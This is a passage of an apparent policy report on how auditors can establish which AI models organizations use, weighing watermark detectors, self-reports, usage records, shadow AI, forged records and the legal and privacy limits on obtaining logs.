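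Style detectors, such as Pangram and GPTZero, look for wording typical of AI, such as unusually frequent use of the word "quietly". They don't need a key or the developer's cooperation, so they can be used on old texts and on output from open-weight models. However, they rely on resemblance, so they can mistake a person's writing for a model's. The EU code calls such methods "forensic detection" and describes them as not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements.

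### Detection rates and paraphrasing

Recent tests of SynthID-Text have produced very different detection rates, even on unaltered text. In *SAMark* (2026), the detector found 99.2% of marked texts in one experiment and 100% in another, with a false positive rate of 1%. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), it found only 6 of 30 (20%). It returned an "uncertain" verdict for the other 24, which would have left a court or an auditor without a usable answer for those texts.

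Paraphrasing seriously damaged watermarks in all the tests, though the extent varied. In the forensic test, 58 of the 59 texts that the detector had initially recognized lost their SynthID mark after a paraphrase. Two other watermarks, KGW and Unigram, did not survive in any text. *SAMark* tested several ways of altering text, and SynthID's detection rate ranged from 22.6% to 53.0% in its main comparison. The paper promotes a rival watermark, which did better in most of its tests, so its researchers had an interest in finding weaknesses in SynthID. But *VOW* (2026) found similar results with other watermarks, none of which remained reliably detectable after a current model paraphrased the text. Swapping in synonyms did less damage.

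Paraphrasing can also create false positives. The forensic test flagged 10 of 184 (5.4%) paraphrased human-written texts that had never been watermarked. With so few texts, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.0% and 9.7%.

The forensic test and *SAMark* appeared before Anthropic began marking Claude's text in August 2026, so they don't measure Anthropic's detector. Anthropic gives no error rates in its own explanation, but it acknowledges that replacing every word would remove the mark, while light editing probably wouldn't.

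Open-weight models pose a more basic problem for watermarking, because anyone who runs one controls the software that adds the mark as it chooses tokens. If the city runs Cedar on its own machines, it can leave the watermark out, and there would be no invoice for the model either.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to put detectable, machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems produce. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for large companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

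The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. It generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark, but accepts a watermark alone for plain text. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, is exempt, according to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026). The 103 organizations that had signed the part for providers by November 18 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission's list of signatories does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Companies that haven't signed have the same legal duty, but must show in some other way that their measures are adequate.

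Anthropic lists 19 models whose text it watermarks. Nearly all of them also produce watermarked text when customers buy access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six older models, the watermark may be missing if the customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Information Age reports that Google already watermarks most of its AI text. In August, OpenAI still described watermarking text as a goal.

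An outside auditor may have trouble getting access to a detector. The code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts because the results can be misleading. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers, and for selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Anthropic doesn't list commercial auditors among its examples, so they might have to work through a client. Each company's detector also recognizes only that company's watermark. The code's signatories have until February 2, 2027, to make their detectors work together, for instance by adding a public signal that shows which detector to use.

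The marking duty leaves out much of what organizations do with AI. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code, very short outputs and messages between machines that no person sees. Under strict conditions, they also exclude technical material that stays inside a company. Grammar corrections and translations don't require a mark either, although Claude marks its translations. All of this work uses tokens, so a seller's usage record would normally include it.

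The duty applies to AI systems, not models as such. A developer who publishes only a model's weights doesn't have to mark anything, though the Commission encourages marking. A company that builds a chatbot on those weights and offers it in the EU must mark the chatbot's output.

### False alarms in a large collection

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 documents, of which 5% are AI-written. The detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

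| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Human-written | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

About 17% of the flagged documents are false alarms, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of human texts. If the false positive rate were 5.4%, as it was for the paraphrased texts in the forensic test, the detector would raise 513 false alarms in the original collection, more than the 450 correct flags.

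The auditor can estimate the overall share of AI-written documents much more reliably than the origin of any one of them:

AI-written share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here, (5.45% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 5%, which is correct. The calculation works only if the auditor knows the detector's error rates for this kind of document. A rate measured on newspaper articles might be wrong for letters about housing benefits.

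### Declared and detected use in publishing

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) compares what newspapers disclose about their AI use with what a detector finds. The sample was 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector, Pangram, labeled 9.1% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI.

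False positives probably explain very little of the 9.1%. When the researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's release, it flagged five, or 0.1%. In a comparison on 1,000 articles, GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles that Pangram labeled human but only 78.4% of those it labeled AI-generated, so the labels on individual articles are less certain. The research team included people from Pangram, which benefits from a reputation for accuracy.

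A flagged article doesn't always mean the reporter used AI. Russell and colleagues found an AI-generated quotation in an article that Pangram otherwise classified as human-written. Somebody had probably sent the quotation to the reporter, who may not have known it was AI-generated. The newspaper's AI bills would not have shown this use, because it was on someone else's account.

Scientific journals have similar gaps, even where disclosure is compulsory. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used the detector Pangram to check 46,500 abstracts submitted to its journals from 2021 to 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), citing Nature, reports that Pangram flagged 23% of those from 2024. In the first half of 2025, it flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, but authors disclosed AI use for only 9% of all submissions,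 so at least three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts had no disclosure. Evanko, of the AACR, concluded that the detector produced "virtually no false positives" and that journal policies can have a limited effect.

Disclosure is even rarer in published papers. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) explicitly disclosed AI use. The AACR's rate is probably higher partly because it asks authors directly when they submit, and their answers may never appear in the paper. The study also covered 5,114 journals, 70% of which had AI policies, and found that the use of AI writing tools had grown about as much in journals with a policy as in those without one.

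Some of the undisclosed use may have been within the rules, since a policy can exempt help with grammar or style. Policies are also often vague. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that 35 of 65 computer science conferences had a disclosure policy. Most borrowed from the policies of four large professional societies, none of which specifies what details authors should give. An honest author could therefore disclose using AI without naming the model.

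### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

| Claim | Self-report | Watermark | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization uses a model | Good evidence if it admits use it would rather hide, but may name only a product | Good evidence that a developer's model worked on a text, if the text is intact, but not of who used it | Strong if a usage record names the model |
| It doesn't use the model | Weak alone, since staff may use AI without saying so | Very weak, because much AI output has no detectable mark | Depends on how many routes the auditor can search |
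| How much it uses | Usually a rough estimate | Can estimate the share of documents, but not tokens or requests | Strong for metered use, weak for flat subscriptions |
| What it uses the model for | Often the only direct explanation, but hard to check | Shows what kind of document the text ended up in | Weak, unless the request log includes content |

Watermarks and records work best together because they miss different kinds of use. Suppose 40 of the housing office's June letters carry Birch's watermark, but the office's account shows no use of Birch that month. Either somebody used another account or the detector is wrong, and 40 false alarms would be unlikely in a small batch of letters. The auditor could then ask the translation agency for its usage records and the staff about their private accounts. Usage records can also reveal coding, scoring and internal work that leaves no watermark.

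A watermark could also help check the model name on a reseller's bill. If a reseller charges for Claude, its longer answers should carry Claude's mark, and an auditor could check stored answers even when it is too late to send test questions. If the mark were missing from many long, unedited answers, that would be suspicious once the auditor had ruled out older models and unusual settings. But Anthropic describes a positive result only as evidence of Claude, so the test apparently couldn't catch a reseller that charged for an expensive Claude model and ran a cheaper one.

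Self-reports and records can be used to check each other on what a model was used for and how much it was used. The office can explain that it uses Birch for translation, and the usage record can show whether the number of tokens is plausible for the number of letters it sent. Translating 500 one-page letters, for example, would not account for 300 million tokens. Purchase and payment records can also help find gaps in government inventories and business surveys, while a survey can pick up free tools that leave no payment record.

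Self-reports and watermarks together provide weaker evidence. A detector can reveal undisclosed AI use in published text, as it did for the newspapers, and an author's explanation can show that a flagged text was only a translation. But neither measures how much the organization uses AI, and both can miss a model that only produces scores or code.

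## How can use escape the records, or the records mislead?

When an employee of a housing office pastes a tenant's letter into a free chatbot at home, the office receives no invoice that could reveal this use. Other use appears in a seller's records under a false customer name, and some documents are forged. Records can also overstate real use, because organizations pay for unused licenses and staff can run up usage to impress a manager.

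### Staff who use their own accounts

Security specialists call AI use that an employer hasn't approved "shadow AI". *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists consumer tools, personal accounts and AI features inside office software as common routes for shadow AI, and warns that they make AI use harder to audit.

In March 2026, the pollster Ipsos and the research institute Epoch AI surveyed 2,021 US adults from a panel designed to represent the population (Ipsos, 2026). Of the 373 who used AI for work, half had used only a personal subscription or no subscription, 33% had used only a service their employer paid for or provided, and 11% had used both. About 61% had therefore used AI for work in ways that normally wouldn't appear in their employer's AI bills.

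This measures who paid, not whether the employer approved. It also covers only people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Epoch AI found that 76% of employed users with an employer's subscription were in that group, but only 38% of those on free plans. The question therefore excluded most free users, including any who used AI only a little for work. In October, Epoch AI started a monthly survey that asks who paid, so a trend should become visible (*Polling on AI usage*, 2026).

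If half of the people who use AI for work do so only through their own accounts, a search of an employer's records is at most about twice as likely to find nothing for an employee who doesn't use AI as for one who does.

Evidence on rule-breaking is less direct. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. The 44% may include people who misused an approved tool. Companies that sell related products have published figures in a similar range. Okta, a security company, reported that 52% of workers used unapproved tools, and Resume Now, a career site, reported that 76% used tools they had found on their own (Human Resources Director, *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, 2026).

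Bans seem to move some AI use to other machines. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whose employers prohibited generative AI. Three participants used it anyway, on their personal laptops rather than their work computers. Another, who sometimes manages colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to such use. These interviews can't show how common the practice is.

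Outsiders have even less evidence. Timm describes a protest, decided in January 2026, in which a losing bidder alleged that a US agency had relied on generative AI instead of its human evaluators. The bidder dropped the argument for lack of evidence. Timm points out that an evaluator's unapproved use would leave no records for a bidder to cite, but the bidder would have had just as little evidence if the evaluators had never used AI.

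An employer can search expense claims for AI subscriptions, which costs little but finds only the subscriptions that staff claim back. It can also scan its own laptops. Canale and Soulis built a free Windows program that looks for AI agents, meaning software in which a model chooses and carries out actions on the user's machine. Once an hour, the program checks which programs are connected to known AI services, whether they also run commands, and which AI tools are installed. It doesn't read what the user writes, and it notifies the user when it finds an agent.

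Canale and Soulis tested the program on one computer with 12 simulated agents and nine ordinary programs. It detected every agent in at least three of five runs and flagged none of the ordinary programs. Two simpler rules, which checked only whether a program held an internet connection and ran commands, each flagged four of the nine ordinary programs. The conditions favored the program because the researchers had used some of the same tests to correct it and scanned within seconds of starting each agent. When they scanned at random moments for an agent that ran on and off, they detected it in 15 of 40 attempts.

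Each scan took only about 0.15 seconds, but the program can't check employees' own phones or laptops, and it missed agents that ran for only a few seconds or inside a virtual Linux system. An anonymous staff survey is probably the cheapest way to check for use on personal devices. It depends on honest answers, but it would at least help an auditor judge how much to trust a search that finds nothing.

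### Customers under false names

A seller can count every request correctly without knowing who sent it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their alleged aim was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used proxy services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

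The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which would look normal for a business. An auditor who searched Anthropic's customer list for DeepSeek would presumably have found nothing, even though Anthropic had metered the requests.

Anthropic used payment records to help identify the actors, but relied mostly on technical data. Supposedly separate accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and kept coordinated hours. Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata, and matched some of the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

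Anthropic competes with the three companies it accused, and it gave its conclusions without the underlying records. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Two other statements lend the accusations some support but don't confirm Anthropic's numbers. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of industrial-scale distillation.

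To catch false customers, a seller has to compare accounts for shared cards, addresses and timing. The seller must monitor all customers continuously, and a shared card can be innocent, as when one accountant pays the bills of several small firms. Stricter identity checks also slow down honest customers. Anthropic tightened its checks for schools, security researchers and startups because fraudsters most often posed as these.

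### Work spread over several suppliers

An organization can stay below a reporting threshold by buying from several suppliers. If cloud companies had to report customers who used more than a million accelerator-hours in a quarter, a customer could buy 300,000 from each of four companies. Its total would be 1.2 million, but none of them would have to report it. An organization might also split its use across suppliers without intending to evade anything. The housing office might buy one model directly and another through a cloud marketplace, while its translation agency uses a third.

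If an office isn't hiding anything, the auditor can add up the payments in the office's ledger and ask its contractors what they use. A customer with something to hide could keep some payments out of the ledger, so its suppliers would have to compare their records. Avellar and Grunewald think their audit of cloud customers' computing would probably need a platform for this, like the one US banks use to share signs of fraud. In the example, the four cloud companies would send their totals to the platform, which would add them up and show that the customer had passed the limit.

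Adding up a customer's purchases across the four companies works only if all four identify the customer by the same name or number. A customer that bought through four subsidiaries would look like four small customers unless the platform also knew who owned them. To find out, suppliers would have to collect ownership records, which are often hard to get abroad. They would also be telling competitors, or a body that competitors use, how much their customers buy.

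Anthropic already shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. These help sellers recognize abusive accounts. To check an organization's total AI use, an auditor would also need a usage figure for that organization from each seller, which the current exchange doesn't appear to provide.

### Forged documents and staged inspections

A buyer that wants to hide its use of Birch could change the model's name on an invoice before giving it to the auditor. Generative AI has made such forgery easier. Robles (2026), in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*, reports an appeals board's finding about a federal contractor. A legal expert told Robles that the government was "fully unprepared for how bad" AI-driven procurement fraud would get. The board found only that the contractor may have used AI, so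 the case is better evidence of a risk than of a trend.

Comparing the invoice with the seller's copy would expose the change. This takes little work, perhaps one inquiry per invoice, if the seller cooperates. But the comparison fails if the sale was genuine and the lie was about who would use the product, as prosecutors allege in the most detailed recent case.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a license. Avellar and Grunewald identify the servers' manufacturer as Super Micro, a US company. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes one defendant as a co-founder and senior vice president of the company, another as a general manager in its Taiwan office, and the third as an outside broker. They allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast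 Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Documents named that company as the user, but a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

According to the indictment, the conspirators then staged thousands of non-working replica servers where the real ones were supposed to be. They showed some to the manufacturer's own auditors in August 2025 and later prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, security cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Fortune (2026) reported that Super Micro said the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls.

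The orders were real, so the buyer's and seller's purchase records would probably have matched. A match is also less reassuring when two of the accused worked for the seller. An electricity meter might not have helped either, because the servers were supposedly in storage, where even real servers would use no power.

If the allegations are true, switching on a single server would have exposed the scheme. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that equipment works, examine labels for tampering, and check the people they meet against a list of names and credentials supplied in advance. Inspectors could get stronger proof by powering on a chip and verifying its identity through its built-in cryptographic key. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but labor-intensive and costly, so they would reserve it for high-risk exports.

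Their cheaper alternative is to ask owners to send in particular chips. BIS, the US export control agency, would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An owner whose chips were already in China would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centers already have to replace some chips, about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 chips, so removing a few more shouldn't burden them much. The agency would need a registry of chip owners, secure storage and trained staff. Nobody has tried this for export controls.

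### Licenses and tokens that overstate use

Ipsos' March survey gives a rough idea of how many licenses go unused. It found that 15% of adults had a paid subscription to Microsoft Copilot, most of them through an employer or school, but only 11% had used Copilot in the previous week. Even if all those users were subscribers, about a quarter of subscribers hadn't used it that week, though some may have used Copilot inside Word without thinking of it as an AI service. For ChatGPT, 7% had a paid subscription and 31% had used it in the previous week, so at least about three-quarters of its weekly users had no paid subscription. An auditor who counted subscriptions would overstate Copilot use and badly understate ChatGPT use.

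A list of each licensed user's last activity would show which licenses are unused. If a product keeps such a list, an administrator can check it in a few minutes.

Usage inflated to meet a target is harder to detect, because the tokens are real. If the city ranked its departments by AI consumption, an employee in the housing office could leave an agent summarizing the same file all night. The seller's count, the invoice and the bank payment would all correctly reflect the tokens used, but a manager who took them as a measure of useful work would be wrong.

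An auditor could compare tokens with finished work before and after a usage ranking began. If tokens per translated letter rose from 2,000 to 50,000 while the letters stayed the same length, somebody should explain the increase, though the reason might be that staff switched to a model that reasons at greater length. The auditor could also count repeated requests without reading them, because identical requests have identical hashes in the request log. This count would miss repeats with even small changes in wording, and somebody with access to the content would then have to judge whether the requests served a purpose. It is much easier to ask first whether rankings or bonuses depend on usage.

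### Which remedies would work against whom

How well each remedy works depends on who is responsible for the misleading records. A careless office keeps incomplete records without meaning to deceive. A firm with a motive might forge documents or buy through a front company. A state can also pressure suppliers and keep inspectors out.

| Remedy | Careless office | Firm with a motive | State |
|---|---|---|---|
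| Sharing between providers | Finds accounts the office forgot | Finds split purchases if the firm's names can be linked | Weak, since front companies and domestic suppliers can hide the total |
| Matching against the seller's copy | Finds most errors in known accounts | Exposes altered invoices, but not a false user behind a real sale | Weak if the state controls the seller |
| Random sampling | Finds common errors | Makes large-scale forgery risky | Useful only where inspectors have access |
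| Whistleblowers | Seldom needed | Can expose collusion | Can reveal secret use, at great personal risk |

For a careless office, the best first step is to match its records against the seller's copy, because this is cheap and the office has no reason to obstruct it. This won't reveal personal accounts, which the office doesn't know about either.

Random sampling saves an auditor from checking everything. If the sample is small compared with the whole collection:

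chance of picking at least one false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^sample size

If 10% of a firm's invoices are false, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance is 26%. The auditor also has to recognize a false record. In the server case, picking dummies at random wouldn't have helped an inspector who looked only at the labels. Sampling also can't find an account that is missing from the list the auditor samples from.

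Sharing information between providers would work best against a firm that splits its purchases under its own name or through subsidiaries with known owners. It would work less well against a state-backed buyer, which could set up companies with no visible connection to each other. Avellar and Grunewald include such buyers among the adversaries they consider when rating their methods, and concede that most of the methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or chip owner. They argue that the methods can still make evasion harder, especially in combination.

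Whistleblowers can help when the people who wrote the records colluded to make every document agree. Someone who packed the servers or moved the labels could have told an inspector which box to open. Employees are less likely to report colleagues for using a chatbot that makes their work easier, as the example of the interviewee who knowingly ignored such use suggests.

Insiders have also provided information about states, as The Guardian's sources did about the Israeli military's use of Azure. But what insiders know can be out of date, which may explain why some of the BBC's sources disagreed with the Pentagon about Claude. A tip is most useful if it includes something an auditor can check, such as an account number, a date or the name of the company that paid.

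## Who can demand the records, and what privacy is lost?

An auditor who receives a tip about an account still needs the right to see its records. In the United States, buyers, official auditors, regulators, litigants and members of the public can demand some records, but few of them can demand the request log.

| Power | Records within reach | Usual grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Contract audit clause | Whatever the seller agreed to keep and show | The clause doesn't cover the record, or showing it would expose other customers |
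| Inspector general | All records of the inspector's own agency, documents from its suppliers | National security in some departments, an overly broad subpoena |
| GAO | Records of most federal agencies, some contractors' records | Foreign intelligence work, some internal deliberations |
| Regulator's subpoena | Documents, data and testimony from companies | Excessive scope or cost, legal privilege |
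| Court discovery | Anything relevant to the lawsuit, including request logs | Irrelevance, disproportionate cost, privilege, privacy |
| Freedom-of-information request | Records that a public body holds and controls | Trade secrets, internal deliberations, personal privacy, classification |

### Contracts and official auditors

A buyer can secure access to records before any dispute arises by writing it into the contract. The housing office could require its seller to keep usage records by model for six years and to answer an auditor's questions directly. But the contract binds only the company that signed it. If an agency translates the office's letters, the office can't demand records from the developer whose model the agency uses, unless the agency passes the duty on to its own suppliers.

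The Inspector General Act gives inspectors general access to all of their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from its suppliers, regardless of contract terms. However, the defense secretary can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general if it involves matters such as intelligence or operational plans, and the inspector general must then tell Congress. Hegseth could therefore try to block an audit of whether the Pentagon has stopped using Claude.

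GAO, which works for Congress, can demand records from most federal agencies and sue an agency that refuses, although it cannot force agencies to hand over some foreign intelligence records. Many federal contracts also let it examine the contractor's records of the work.

### Regulators' demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can demand records from companies that sell AI. It has authorized its staff to use civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, when investigating AI products. The New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services* explains that these demands can obtain documents, information and testimony.

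In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. An auditor tracing a purchase through a cloud marketplace would want some of this information. The agency later demanded information from seven companies about how chatbots affect children and teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

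The FTC doesn't appear to have used any of these demands to check what customers say about their AI use. It could if a company deceived consumers about its AI. But the agency generally keeps what it collects confidential, so an outside auditor would learn little unless the FTC brought a case or published its findings.

### Public requests and the National Archives memo

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its AI contracts and invoices under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency may black out prices that the seller treats as confidential. Prompts are harder to get, partly because the agency may never have kept them.

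In August 2026, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* told agencies that using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. Agencies have to consider what they did with the material, including whether they relied on it for a decision, shared it or stored it in their own systems. Contracts and other purchasing documents are likely to be records. Query results that nobody acts on and logs that an employee keeps only as a reminder are likely not to be.

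Under the memo, material that merely sits on a third-party platform such as ChatGPT or Claude has not necessarily been "received" by the agency. Suppose a federal housing official asks a model to score an application, reads the score on the screen and rejects the applicant. Because the official relied on the score, the agency arguably should document it. But if the official saves nothing, the agency may have no evidence that the score existed, and an auditor would have to ask the model's seller.

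Even when material counts as a record, agencies may not have to keep it for long. They may destroy a record needed for less than 180 days once they no longer need it, unless they need it to meet a financial or legal obligation, and an intermediate record as soon as they have created the later record. An agency that turns an AI draft into a final report could therefore keep the report and the invoice but not the draft.

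The memo has practical advantages. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that government-wide AI deals from the General Services Administration (GSA) had more than 3.4 million users in May, and storing every abandoned question would create a huge archive of little value. The memo covers the Federal Records Act, not FOIA, which has its own test, but an agency cannot release a log under FOIA if it never kept one. *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the Army issued separate guidance in 2025 on keeping its AI tools compliant with FOIA.

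### Privacy law on records held by others

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in canceled checks and deposit slips because he had shared the information with the bank. Under this rule, which courts call the third-party doctrine, investigators didn't need a search warrant. A company's AI invoices look much like the records in *Miller*. Congress later gave individuals' bank records some protection, but that law doesn't cover corporations.

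The doctrine has since narrowed. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining seven days of a person's phone location data is a Fourth Amendment search, which normally requires a warrant. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Court applied the same reasoning to about two hours of location data held by Google. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that the majority also named emails, documents, photographs and calendars as things people reasonably view as their own, even on a company's servers.

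A prompt with a letter pasted into it resembles an email or a document, so there is a good argument for giving it the same protection. Usage records are harder to classify. A company's monthly token total is similar to a bank record, but a minute-by-minute history of one employee's requests is more like location data. Justice Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could eventually cover Amazon purchases and Google searches, but WilmerHale stresses that this isn't the law today.

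Investigators may also start without a suspect and ask a seller which customers used a certain model or asked about a certain subject. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that state courts have disagreed about similar requests to search engines. Colorado's supreme court held in 2023 that police needed a warrant to find everyone who had searched for particular words, while Pennsylvania's held in 2025 that they didn't.

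The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds rules for companies that store or process communications. In a criminal investigation, the government normally needs:

- a warrant for content, such as messages and attached files
- a court order, supported by specific facts, for most other customer records
- only a subpoena for basic details, such as the customer's name, connection times and means of payment

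Under the Stored Communications Act, the government would probably need a court order to get a seller's count of tokens by model, and would need a warrant to get a prompt. Congress wrote the act for email and remote computing, so how it applies to AI services is not fully settled. The act generally lets a seller give records other than content to a private party, but stops it from volunteering them to the government except in cases such as emergencies. The seller's contract may still forbid disclosure to anyone. An auditor can usually avoid these difficulties by getting the customer's written consent.

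In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, whether or not it is content. It covers a usage record that lists employees as well as a prompt that names a tenant, but normally not a company's monthly token total. To handle personal information, the auditor needs a lawful basis, such as a legal duty or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh, and may collect only what the purpose requires. Stricter rules apply to information about matters such as health. If names in a record are replaced with codes, the GDPR still covers the record as long as its holder can reverse them.

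A US subpoena doesn't by itself justify sending personal data from Europe. The GDPR recognizes a foreign court's order only if an international agreement supports it, although a company may have other lawful grounds for the transfer.

### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much more a request log exposes than a bill. The newspapers wanted users' conversations because billing records could not show whether ChatGPT had reproduced a news article or whether someone had used it to get around a paywall. A free ChatGPT user has no bill, and a subscriber's bill shows only a flat fee.

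According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute later centered on 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which OpenAI had picked at random. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded API customers and the business and school versions of ChatGPT. It did not exclude personal accounts that employees used for work, so it may contain their employers' documents.

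OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

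A search limited to matches would have let OpenAI decide what counted as a match. It also couldn't have shown how common copying was, because that requires counting the conversations without copying. Measuring that rate requires far fewer than 20 million conversations, though. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in 0.1% of conversations, a random sample of 100,000 would usually give an estimate between 0.08% and 0.12%. A larger sample is more useful for finding examples of particular works, and the consolidated case combines 16 lawsuits, according to the National Law Review (2026).

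OpenAI removed or masked personal details before giving access, and says that its controls prevent the Times from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant. These measures reduce the harm, but a conversation can identify someone without naming them. If the only pharmacist in a small town mentions their job and town while asking for advice about a divorce, those details may be enough to identify them.

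According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million output logs on top of the 20 million already requested. The additional logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text. OpenAI also says that the Times and the magistrate judge relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the demands as unreasonable, but it is right that the users had no part in the lawsuit.

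A court that only needed to know which model an organization used would have less reason to order the disclosure of text, because usage records would show the model.

### What token counts reveal

Usage records can reveal secrets even when they contain no text. Suppose a manufacturer's legal department normally uses about 20 million tokens a week. One week it uses 180 million, 97% of them input, and much of the work happens at night. The legal department of a smaller competitor has a similar surge. An employee of the AI seller who saw both records could guess that lawyers on each side were reading many documents before a merger, and could buy shares in the smaller company. The guess might be wrong, since a lawsuit between the two companies could produce the same pattern.

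A military unit's usage records could reveal its plans. If its translation requests in one language rose tenfold one night, an adversary who saw the counts might expect an operation in a country where people speak that language. Records that separate usage by model, office and hour give auditors better evidence, but they also reveal more to any adversary who obtains them.

In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, Tillipman (2026) is more concerned about the seller itself. A seller can keep its promise not to train models on a customer's data and still learn when the customer uses a feature, which tasks the customer abandons and how often the model refuses. These patterns may reveal a government agency's priorities, its weaknesses or what it will want to buy next.

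### The GSA clause

GSA tried to deal with this in a new contract clause. The March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted logs and metadata as government data. It excluded technical data with no "government usage context" and gave token counts, performance metrics and processing times as examples, but it didn't define the phrase.

Tillipman found the same gap in the revised June draft. Whether a token count was protected depended on what it revealed, but the draft gave no test for deciding. The contractor would classify its own records without having to document how, and the government could request only documentation that already existed. She proposed asking whether a record exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether someone could infer this from several records together.

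GSA included a similar test in the final clause. A record, alone or with others, is government usage context if it exists because the government used the model under the contract and reveals how the government works. It also qualifies if it reasonably supports "a material inference" about nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Contractors can't assume a token count is harmless just because it is technical. An agency's annual total probably wouldn't qualify, but hourly counts from a negotiating team easily could.

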